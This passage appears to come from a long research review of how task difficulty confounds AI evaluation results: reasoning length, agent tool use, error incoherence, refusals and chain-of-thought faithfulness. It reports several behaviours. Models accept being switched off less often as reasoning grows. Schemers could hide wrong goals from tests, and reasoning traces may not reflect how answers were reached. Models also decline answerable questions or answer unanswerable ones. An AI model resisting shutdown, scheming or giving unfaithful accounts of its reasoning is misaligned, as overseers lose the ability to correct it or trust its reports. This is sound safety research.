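The most direct check on a within-task correlation is to set the reasoning length and see whether accuracy changes in the same way. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both imposed and natural lengths on the same questions. In their "controlled" setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget. In the "natural" setup, they left the length up to the model and ranked five answers to each question by length.

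They designed questions on which long reasoning might reduce accuracy. In one set, the model has to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly 100% of these questions correctly with little reasoning and 85% to 90% with the most reasoning. This happened in both setups, so the within-task correlation and the experiment agree.

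On the same questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest when the researchers left the length to the model, but there was no such fall when they set the reasoning budget. We would expect this if the irrelevant numbers sometimes distract the model, making it both write more and answer wrongly. However, a larger budget lengthened the reasoning only modestly, so the experiment may never have reached the lengths at which DeepSeek-R1 failed.

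Results were similar on logic puzzles. When models chose how long to reason, longer traces were less accurate in most models, but imposing a length had mixed effects. Gema and colleagues read the traces and found that in the shortest ones the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed earlier deductions. The approach a model takes on a given run therefore seems to influence both the length of its trace and its accuracy.

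A reader commenting on the LessWrong post that presented *Inverse Scaling in Test Time Compute* argued that a model may become confused on a particular attempt, and that the confusion causes both the length and the error. This is a good objection to the natural setup but a much weaker one to the controlled setup, because Gema and colleagues averaged accuracy over all runs with the same requested budget, so confused runs count equally in every group.

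Experiments that set the reasoning budget sometimes show more harm from longer reasoning than the correlation does. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With larger reasoning budgets, the predictions of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear decline as length increased. With more reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples with known grades largely corrected this.

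The harm is specific to such questions. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

The researchers also applied the controlled setup to questions about being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. Neither difficulty nor a confused attempt can explain the fall, because the researchers set the budget. But asking a model to think harder may invite more introspection, so the cause could be the instruction rather than the length of the reasoning. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline.

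Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue by inserting "Wait" and found that accuracy rose at first and then fell. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, accuracy was still higher at almost three times the usual length, and the large drop came at about 40 times the usual length. Few runs get that long without intervention, so the drop can't explain why a model's longer runs fail more often than its shorter ones.

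Ghosal and colleagues also compared two ways of using about 16,000 tokens. A single extended trace lowered that model's accuracy by 11.8 points compared with ordinary reasoning, while dividing the tokens among separate runs and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points. Some of this gain comes from the voting. The contrast with Bulut's nine comparisons makes sense, because Ghosal and colleagues extended traces that the model had already finished, while Bulut continued traces in which the model still had work to do.

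Later studies mostly agree about large budgets. Zhou, Ling and colleagues found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that each additional token helps less as the budget grows, and that extended reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found flat or negative returns on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

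### How accuracy changes along a trace

Ballon and colleagues found that models answered more accurately when they had more of their own trace, but shorter traces were also associated with higher accuracy. These findings are compatible because having more of a trace can help on almost every question, even though the questions that need the longest traces are still the hardest.

More reasoning did not help on every question. On GPQA-Diamond, 7% to 11% of questions went from a right answer with no trace to a wrong answer with the full trace, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice exam.

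They also tested how hard it is to recover from a bad start. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had another, usually stronger, model continue them. On GPQA-Diamond, the second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when it received the first fifth of the trace, but in only 25% to 50% when it received the first four fifths. This seems to strongly support the idea that wrong text biases what follows.

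But difficulty is a confounder here too. At each cut, Ballon and colleagues kept only the questions that the first model would still have answered wrongly. Four fifths of the way through its trace, the first model has solved many of the easier questions, so the remaining ones are harder on average. The second model would then recover less often even if the extra text didn't influence it. They could separate the two explanations by comparing early and late cuts only on questions that the first model got wrong at both.

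### Tool calls that leave the usual path

Lee makes the strongest causal claim from same-task runs. The tasks come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software work in which agents can use 604 tools. For each task, Lee defines a canonical set *C*, the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. If *T* is the set of tools in a run, its adherence is the overlap between the two sets divided by their union:

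$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

If the canonical set has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4 = 0.5.

In 488 cases where a model had both successes and failures on a task, adherence was on average 0.060 higher in the successful runs. Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The gap was still 0.053 after adjustment for run length. It was close to zero in the first half of the runs and appeared only later. After a call outside the canonical set, the next call was also 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it.

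Lee concludes that agents drift off the path by chance, that each deviation makes another more likely, and that the drift causes the failure. On this view, a single wrong turn at the start can't explain the failure, because there is no early gap.

The same pattern would appear if leaving the path were a symptom of an earlier mistake. For example, an agent might open the wrong file with the right tool. Adherence records only tool names, so it would not reflect the mistake until the usual tools stopped giving useful results and the agent tried others. Lee reports that agents retry a failed tool after about 47% of errors, and retrying an unusual tool would also make deviations follow one another.

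Some of the gap may also follow from the definition of failure, since a run that doesn't finish its task often hasn't called the tools for finishing it. Lee illustrates the drift with a task whose canonical tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same choices for the first five, then switched to another tool, made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and ended without writing the file. Its low adherence is partly due to the missing final step. In the analysis by stage, the gap was 0.015 after three quarters of the run and 0.039 at the end, so most of it arose in the last quarter.

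One of Lee's own checks fits the causal account poorly. If deviations build on each other and cause failure, runs that deviate earlier should fail more often, because their deviations have more time to accumulate. But the time of the first deviation had almost no correlation with success (−0.02).

Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody restarted any runs to test this. The estimate assumes that a restarted run will have the adherence of a successful run, and that adherence has the full effect suggested by the correlation. But a restarted run is another run of the same model on the same task, and about 49% of runs on the contested tasks succeeded. Restarting should therefore raise the success rate by roughly 4 or 5 percentage points, about half the gain Lee estimates. It would also discard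 the work already done.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that even this may be optimistic. *Continue or Restart?* used recorded runs to simulate restarting those whose predicted chance of success was below the median after 20,000 tokens. With a total limit of 75,000 tokens, the share of tasks solved was between 0.66 points lower and 1.98 points higher than when the same number of runs were restarted at random. Any difference came mainly from choosing which tasks to restart rather than from recognizing bad attempts.

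### Where the evidence agrees and what would settle the rest

Interventions and within-task correlations give matching results in a few cases. More reasoning lowers Claude Opus 4's accuracy on questions with distracting numbers whether the model or the researcher sets the length, and abandoned attempts are associated with failure in both ordinary and edited traces. The results differ for moderate increases in length. Longer runs of the same task tend to fail more often, but accuracy rose when Ghosal and colleagues made models reason somewhat longer than usual, and when Bulut gave Ministral-3 more tokens. The relationship between length and the consistency of a model's errors also reverses depending on whether the model or the researcher sets the length. A within-task correlation combines the effect of the extra text with the effect of whatever led the model to write it, and for moderate lengths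 the second effect seems to be larger.

A researcher could find out whether abandoned attempts do harm by repeating the deletion test on a random sample of correct and incorrect runs. They would cut each trace off at the end of an abandoned attempt and sample new continuations under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model continues from |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The whole partial trace |
| Attempt deleted | The partial trace without the abandoned attempt |
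| Matched deletion | The partial trace without an equally long passage that later steps don't use |
| Fresh start | The question alone, with the same total number of tokens |

If abandoned attempts do particular harm, deleting them will help more than the matched deletion. If both deletions help equally, the model does better with less old text of any kind. Comparison with the fresh start shows whether keeping the rest of the trace helps. With one continuation per trace, the researcher would need about 400 traces per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as DeepSeek-R1's (20.9% against 29.4%). Fewer traces would be enough if each went through all four conditions.

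Length needs a different test, in which the researcher takes runs that are still unfinished at, say, 8,000 tokens and randomly assigns each to answer immediately, continue, or start again. All of these runs are already long, so any difference between the groups comes from what happens next. An operator with a long-running model has to make the same decision.

For tool calls, Lee proposes copying a run at the three-quarter point. One copy continues unchanged, while the other gets either a prompt that steers the agent toward the usual tools or a reset to a standard sequence of them. Both copies share everything up to that point, including any mistake that doesn't show up in adherence. A third copy should get a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention the tools, since any interruption might make the agent reconsider its approach. If drifting off the path causes failure, steering the agent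 back should raise its success rate above the third copy's. If an earlier mistake causes both the drift and the failure, the agent will return to the usual tools and still fail.

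## A disputed safety conclusion: longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues find that the longer models reason or act, the less consistent their errors are. They conclude that advanced AI on complex tasks will be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Some of their evidence compares different questions, so task difficulty could explain both the longer reasoning and the less consistent errors. When they hold the question fixed, the result depends on whether the model or the researcher sets the reasoning length.

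The conclusion matters because consistent and inconsistent failures need different remedies. Much safety research concerns an AI system that competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and perhaps seizes power to achieve it. Such a system would keep failing in the same direction. In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues give an example of inconsistent failure, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

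If five copies of a model make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote removes many of them, but it does not correct a wrong goal that all five share. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be irreversible. They infer that research should focus relatively more on flaws in the training objective and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimizer. One such flaw is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

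### How the measure depends on difficulty

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Its bias is the distance between its average result and the correct one, and its variance is how much the single results scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a set of tasks *i*:

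$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake on a given task, and a value of 1 means all of its error is scatter.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues apply this to unit tests, which are automatic checks of a program. A result *y* is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. If the model's code passes one test with probability *p*, then

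$$\text{error} = E[(1-y)^2] = 1-p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

and the error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

For a single test, then, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. A test that the model passes in 80% of runs scores 0.8, and one that it passes in 10% scores 0.1. (If it always passes, there is no error to divide up.)

With several equally weighted tests, the measure is an average of their pass rates that gives more weight to tests that fail more often:

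$$\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

If we pick one of the failures at random and have the model try that task again, the error-incoherence is the chance that the new attempt passes the test.

Four invented groups of ten tests show what this implies for comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Group | Pass rates of the ten tests | Overall pass rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine always pass, one never does | 90% | 0 |
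| B | Each passes 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9 |
| C | Each passes half the time | 50% | 0.5 |
| D | Five always pass, five never do | 50% | 0 |

Groups A and B have the same average pass rate but almost opposite error-incoherence scores. Group C is harder than both by the same amount, and its error-incoherence is higher than A's but lower than B's. A difference in error-incoherence between two groups of tasks can therefore come entirely from the mix of pass rates in each, and adjusting for the average pass rate does not remove it.

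### Questions sorted by reasoning length

In their main experiment, a pooled comparison, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams, software repair and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, or its number of actions on coding tasks, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning.

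They acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, since accuracy fell as average length grew. But lower pass rates alone can't explain the rise in error-incoherence, because on a single test a lower pass rate means *less* of it. The rise is more like the step from group A to group C. On easy questions, the model may make the few remaining errors every time, because it has a firm misconception or the answer key is wrong, while on harder questions it may be right in some runs and wrong in others.

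The pass rate could directly account for part of the trend in o3-mini. On the coding tasks, this model had the steepest rise in error-incoherence, and unlike the other models, it fully solved a larger share of the tasks on which it took more actions.

Other details suggest that much of the pattern comes from the questions. On GPQA, the level and slope of error-incoherence were nearly identical for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate. Models, even those from different companies, also tended to reason longest about the same questions. GPQA's official difficulty labels were only weakly related to reasoning length, so adjusting for them would not have helped much.

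Whether difficulty is a confounder here depends on the claim. In an online reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's coauthors, predicts that as smarter models take on more complex tasks, their errors will be more incoherent. This prediction is about hard tasks, so it could hold even if reasoning length has no effect of its own. It does depend on the pattern continuing for tasks that are hard for future models, and extending from exam questions and software bugs to the failures that safety researchers fear. Shortening a model's reasoning would make its errors more consistent only if longer reasoning itself makes them less consistent.

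### Longer and shorter runs of the same question

To rule out difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. On both GPQA and the coding tasks, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Neither differences between questions nor a tendency for long runs to fail more often can explain this result.

It is less clear that the longer runs were worse. For any single unit test, error-incoherence can change only if the pass rate changes. If the overall pass rate stays about the same while error-incoherence rises, some tests must pass more often and others less often. Suppose the shorter runs always pass one test and never pass another, while the longer runs pass each of them half the time. Both groups of runs have an overall pass rate of 50%, but error-incoherence is 0 for the shorter runs and 0.5 for the longer ones. The longer runs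 sometimes fail the first test, but they also sometimes pass the second, which the shorter runs never do. Whether that is worse overall depends on which failures are more harmful.

On multiple-choice questions, a model's wrong answers can also vary between runs. If a model is right in 60% of runs and picks the same wrong option in the rest, its error-incoherence is 0.60, using squared distance as above. If it instead divides its errors equally among three wrong options, the value rises to 0.73. Variation among wrong answers is closer to what people usually mean by inconsistent errors, but the measure doesn't separate it from a change in pass rates.

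On GPQA, the different worked examples in the prompts could contribute to both reasoning length and scatter. The coding runs did not vary in this way. Each half also had only about 15 runs per question, while the researchers found that their estimates needed about 30 to stabilize, but this should affect both halves about equally.

### Larger reasoning budgets

Hägele and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning directly, using the settings that AI companies offer. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini at low, medium and high, and gave Sonnet 4 budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On GPQA, higher settings made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. By contrast, error-incoherence was higher in naturally long runs than in naturally short ones, and this difference was much larger.

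If longer reasoning by itself made errors inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence, but they reduced it. This makes it more likely that something else in a run causes both the length and the inconsistency. For example, a model that wavers between two options may write more before choosing, and may choose differently from run to run.

The budget result doesn't establish that extra reasoning makes a model's mistakes more consistent, either. Suppose a model solves one question in 70% of runs and always gives the same wrong answer to another. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the model's error-incoherence is 0.21 / 1.30 = 0.16. If a larger budget lets it solve the first question every time, error-incoherence falls to 0 because the only mistakes left are those on the second question, which haven't changed.

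A budget may also change more than the length of the reasoning. The companies don't publish how their settings work, and Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets improve the models' ability to backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this by measuring how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces. Its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, questions where "Wait" appeared more often had *higher* error-incoherence.

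Ghosal and colleagues imposed length in a cruder way and got a different result: when they forced a model to continue by inserting "Wait", its answers became more random. Hägele and colleagues reply that inserted words may not reflect natural overthinking, which is fair, but the same doubt applies to budgets. Ghosal and colleagues also used a different measure, the spread of all the answers, right and wrong, whereas error-incoherence is a share of the error.

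Althoubi found that wrong answers to the same problem agree with each other more often when reasoning is on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning generally makes a model's errors less consistent. But reasoning also changes which problems still produce wrong answers, so the finding doesn't isolate its effect on any one problem.

### Objections to the causal reading

A critic on the forum LessWrong accepts the correlation within questions but suggests that it comes from how the questions are built, not from the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more, because an obscure wrong answer may take ten steps to justify, compared with one for an obvious wrong answer. Runs that reason longer would then end in a greater variety of answers, whichever model was answering.

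This is a good reason not to treat the median split as showing how models lose track of their goals. But the explanation has two versions with different predictions. In the first, longer reasoning leads a model to additional answers, so larger budgets should increase the variety. For most models, the share of error due to variance fell slightly instead. In the second, a model already heading for an obscure answer needs more text to reach it, so the answer determines the length and a larger budget need not increase variety. The second version fits the budget results better.

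### Objections to the definition and the forecast

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, disputes the paper's definition of incoherence, its claims about model size and its conclusions about future AI, but not its results on reasoning length. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, but nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. RobertM sees no reason to infer that such a model would fail to coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan, but this model could be extremely good at doing so.

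The dispute about model size is partly about which experiments to count. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and about the same or higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. RobertM notes that for Gemma 3, another model family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five question groups. Sohl-Dickstein replies that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the paper's three settings.

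Neither of those settings is strong evidence about large language models. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The other used small models, with at most about 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. RobertM objects that the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it can't represent the pursuit of a wrong goal.

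The measure itself could produce the trend on hard questions. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which the average answer is a geometric mean. When a model names a single option in each run, this mean puts nearly all its weight on the most frequent option. If that option is correct, the bias is close to zero and the error-incoherence is about 1, however rare the errors are. Otherwise it is approximately

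$$\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

where *q* is the share of runs that choose the most frequent option and *p* is the share that choose the correct one. A small model that picks the right option in 20% of runs and the same wrong option in 80% scores 0.25. A larger model that is right in 60% of runs scores about 1. It makes half as many errors and looks four times as incoherent. (For Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the main results use probabilities that the model assigns to every option, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly.)

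In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the original paper's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. They also argue that answers can vary for reasons other than incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options and choose almost at random when forced to pick one.

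To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and sampled 20 answers to each from every model. Another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Answers from standard OpenAI and Anthropic models fell into an average of about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that these models are coherent. They also didn't vary reasoning length or task difficulty. Their results still make it harder to interpret the safety questions in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample. That example had one of the highest variances in the dataset, and the model may not have had a settled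 preference.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it to say explicitly that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. He still defends the forecast and calls the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". He would also prefer the model in RobertM's example, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies and over time.

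RobertM's most serious objection is that the paper rules out by assumption deceptive schemers, models that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test. A schemer that answers science questions as well as it can would make the same kinds of mistakes as any other model, so we could learn nothing about its goal from its error-incoherence.

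Hägele and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They can measure bias only where the correct result is known, which excludes hidden and open-ended goals. They did not investigate why longer runs have less consistent errors. They believe that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed training objective. They expect bias to dominate as models improve when the objective is flawed, so the forecast of accidents applies only to goals that nobody trained into the model.

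### Experiments that would settle the dispute

In the coding data, a retry is more likely to pass a failed unit test when the task takes many actions than when it takes few. An operator who can detect the failure and undo its consequences can use this correlation to decide when to retry, whether or not the number of actions causes the difference.

The experiment proposed earlier to test the effect of length would also show whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. At each question's median length, researchers would randomly assign unfinished runs to answer immediately or continue. They should then measure the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical, because this chance, unlike error-incoherence, doesn't rise automatically with the pass rate. If continuing makes wrong answers agree less often, the extra reasoning causes some of the inconsistency. If the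 immediate wrong answers are just as inconsistent, the inconsistency was there before the runs became long. Some questions should have free-form answers, so that agreement doesn't depend on a short list of options.

Testing the safety forecast requires a different experiment, using models that have a known wrong goal. Researchers already train such models on purpose, but many of them would be poor test subjects. When Graham and colleagues asked one model trained to write insecure code to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. Its failures would look inconsistent on tasks of any length. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored normal consistency in two other models, which had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, but the number of trials was small.

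A researcher could use the same method to train a model with a wrong goal and check that it reliably acts on that goal in short tasks. The researcher would then give the model increasingly long tasks, each with the same opportunity to serve the wrong goal at the user's expense. If Hägele and colleagues are right, the model will take that opportunity less reliably as the tasks get longer, and more of its failures will serve no goal. If it takes the opportunity as often in 500-step tasks as in five-step tasks, inconsistent mistakes on exams and bug-fixing tasks are no reason to worry less about wrong goals.

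## Safety conclusions about refusals and visible reasoning

Developers want models to decline questions they can't answer. They also want a model's visible reasoning to show how it reached its answer and whether it misbehaved. Researchers measure both on sets of tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks can change the results.

### Refusals that look like reliability

Suppose two models receive the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Both are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. The first model answers everything, while the second declines 60 of the hard questions without regard to which ones it would get wrong.

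| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 90 of 100 correct | 30 of 100 correct | 120 of 200 correct (60%) |
| Declines 60 hard questions | 90 of 100 correct | 12 of 40 correct | 102 of 140 correct (73%) |

The second model looks more reliable because 71% of the questions it answered were easy, compared with 50% for the first model. When both models' scores are reweighted to the same mix of questions, each model scores 60%.

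Declining may still be the better policy. The second model gives 38 wrong answers instead of 80, but also 18 fewer right ones. Users are better off with it if a wrong answer does more than 3/7 as much harm as a right answer does good. But its 73% accuracy is no reason to trust it more than the first model on a question that both answer.

Some models might be better at choosing which questions to decline. If a third model declined 60 of the 70 hard questions it would have got wrong, it would be right on 30 of the 40 hard questions it answered (75%) and on 120 of 140 overall (86%). Its advantage would remain with difficulty held fixed, because the other two models score only 30% on the hard questions they answer.

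To tell the second model from the third, a researcher needs to know how each would have done on the questions it declined. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking those questions again with a prompt that required an answer. They summarize the results in a Refusal Index, the rank correlation across questions between a model's chance of refusing and its chance of being wrong.

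They can't observe these chances directly, so they assume that a refusal or an error happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a threshold. They find the correlation ρ between the two hidden quantities that best fits the counts, and convert it to a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

The second model in the example has an index of about 0.59, and the third has one close to 1. A model that declined 60 questions at random from all 200 would score about 0. The index therefore gives the second model a lot of credit for recognizing hard questions. Pan and colleagues intend this because they want refusals to increase with difficulty. But a high index doesn't show that a model can tell which of several equally hard questions it will get wrong.

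Their experiments confirm that accuracy on answered questions is a poor measure of reliability. They gave five models the same factual questions with four prompts that encouraged different levels of caution. On a normalized scale, accuracy on answered questions rose by 0.49 on average between the least and most cautious runs, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 0.80. The models and questions stayed the same, so the choice of which questions to answer changed the conclusion. The Refusal Index rose by only 0.07 on average, but changes for individual models ranged from −0.19 to +0.42, so it isn't equally stable for every model.

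Test designers face the same problem when people skip items. If the chance of skipping depends on what the answer would have been, the missing answer is "not missing at random", a standard term that *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) explains. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyzes a test in which ability affected whether people answered, mostly on the mathematics items. Ignoring the skipped answers affected the estimates of item difficulty. Estimating difficulty from a leaderboard without counting refusals could repeat this mistake. A question that models answer only when they know the answer would look easy, even if most models declined it.

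### Refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones

A model may also decline for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic questions, each either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. A meaningless option such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect.

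When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked the declined questions again, the models were right about 66% of the time. Their average accuracy on all the questions without the option was about 79%, so they had declined harder questions than average. They also chose "Unknown" more often on the harder of the two question sets. But the main comparison uses the same questions with and without the option, so difficulty can't explain the option's effect. The models may have known only about a third of the answers to the declined questions, since knowing a third and guessing the rest would also give a score of about 66%.

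Other models instead answer when they should decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They made some of these by deleting the context from ordinary mathematics and science questions. Their main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

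In a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, two models with reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. All models received the same questions, and the score includes every unanswerable question, so a model can't improve it by choosing easy ones. Differences in difficulty therefore can't explain the gap, and no adjustment is needed. The main analysis groups questions by why they are unanswerable. Grouping them by difficulty as well would help show where the models fail to abstain.

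They also varied the reasoning budget of one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Larger budgets raised accuracy, but abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Difficulty can't explain these trends either, because the researchers set the budgets. Interruption might explain them. A model that has to stop after 512 tokens may express doubt because it hasn't finished, whether or not the question has an answer.

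Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning traces and then answered definitively. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Reading the trace could therefore reveal problems that don't show in the answer, if the trace at least partly reflects how the model reached that answer.

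### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 traces for each question, then removed sentences from the end of each trace and asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same after the cuts, the model may have reached it first and then written the trace to justify it.

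The table gives their results for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is their measure of how much the answer depended on the trace, averaged over the places where they cut it. A value of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

| Questions | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Most answers that removing the trace could change | Dependence on trace |
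|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 100% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 78% | 0.11 |
| MMLU (exams) | 68% | 71% | 61% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 34% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 22% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 8% | 0.02 |

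The fourth column follows from the second and third. Each question has one right answer, so the answers with and without the trace can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. On ARC Easy, the model is wrong 4% of the time with the trace and 4% without it, so the two answers can differ on at most 8% of questions, however closely the model follows its trace. Across the eight sets, the model appears to depend less on its trace where it is more accurate without one (rank correlation −0.92).

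Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty directly by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. On easier sums, models more often gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, which shows that difficulty affects this measure of faithfulness.

Whether task difficulty changes faithfulness itself depends on the definition of faithfulness. If a faithful trace is one the model needed, then traces on easy questions are less faithful. But a trace the model didn't need can still be accurate. A model might add 12 and 15 without writing anything down and then correctly describe how it did so. A test of whether the model needed the trace can't distinguish that description from a made-up justification.

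The study's best-known finding is that larger models are often less faithful. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Both models received the same questions, but a question can be hard for the smaller model and easy for the larger one. A better test would give the larger model longer sums than the smaller one, chosen so that both models solve their sums equally often without a reasoning trace.

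Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three other families of models. They noticed that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, so their answers stay the same with or without a trace. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled:

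$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness} = \frac{P(\text{same answer with and without trace})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling})}$$

Before the correction, unfaithfulness was almost unrelated to accuracy (an R² of 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Afterwards the R² was 0.74, and more accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues warn against using changed answers to measure faithfulness.

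Some of that relationship comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A scores 1 / 1 = 1. A model that always picks the right one of four options scores 1 / 0.25 = 4, because the right answer keeps the same letter after shuffling only one time in four. Neither model's answers depend on the trace, yet the accurate one looks four times as unfaithful. The R² of 0.74 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but the limit on how many correct answers can change doesn't depend on that figure.

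In the Llama 2 family, larger models looked less faithful both before and after the correction. Bentham and colleagues also found that the 13-billion-parameter version looked most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums, so the most faithful size didn't depend on difficulty. With only three sizes to compare, they could easily have missed a difference. Larger models may be less faithful, but differences in how hard the questions are for each model could still explain the results.

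### Hints that models don't mention

Another test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint when the model follows it. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. They used six types of hint in questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes.

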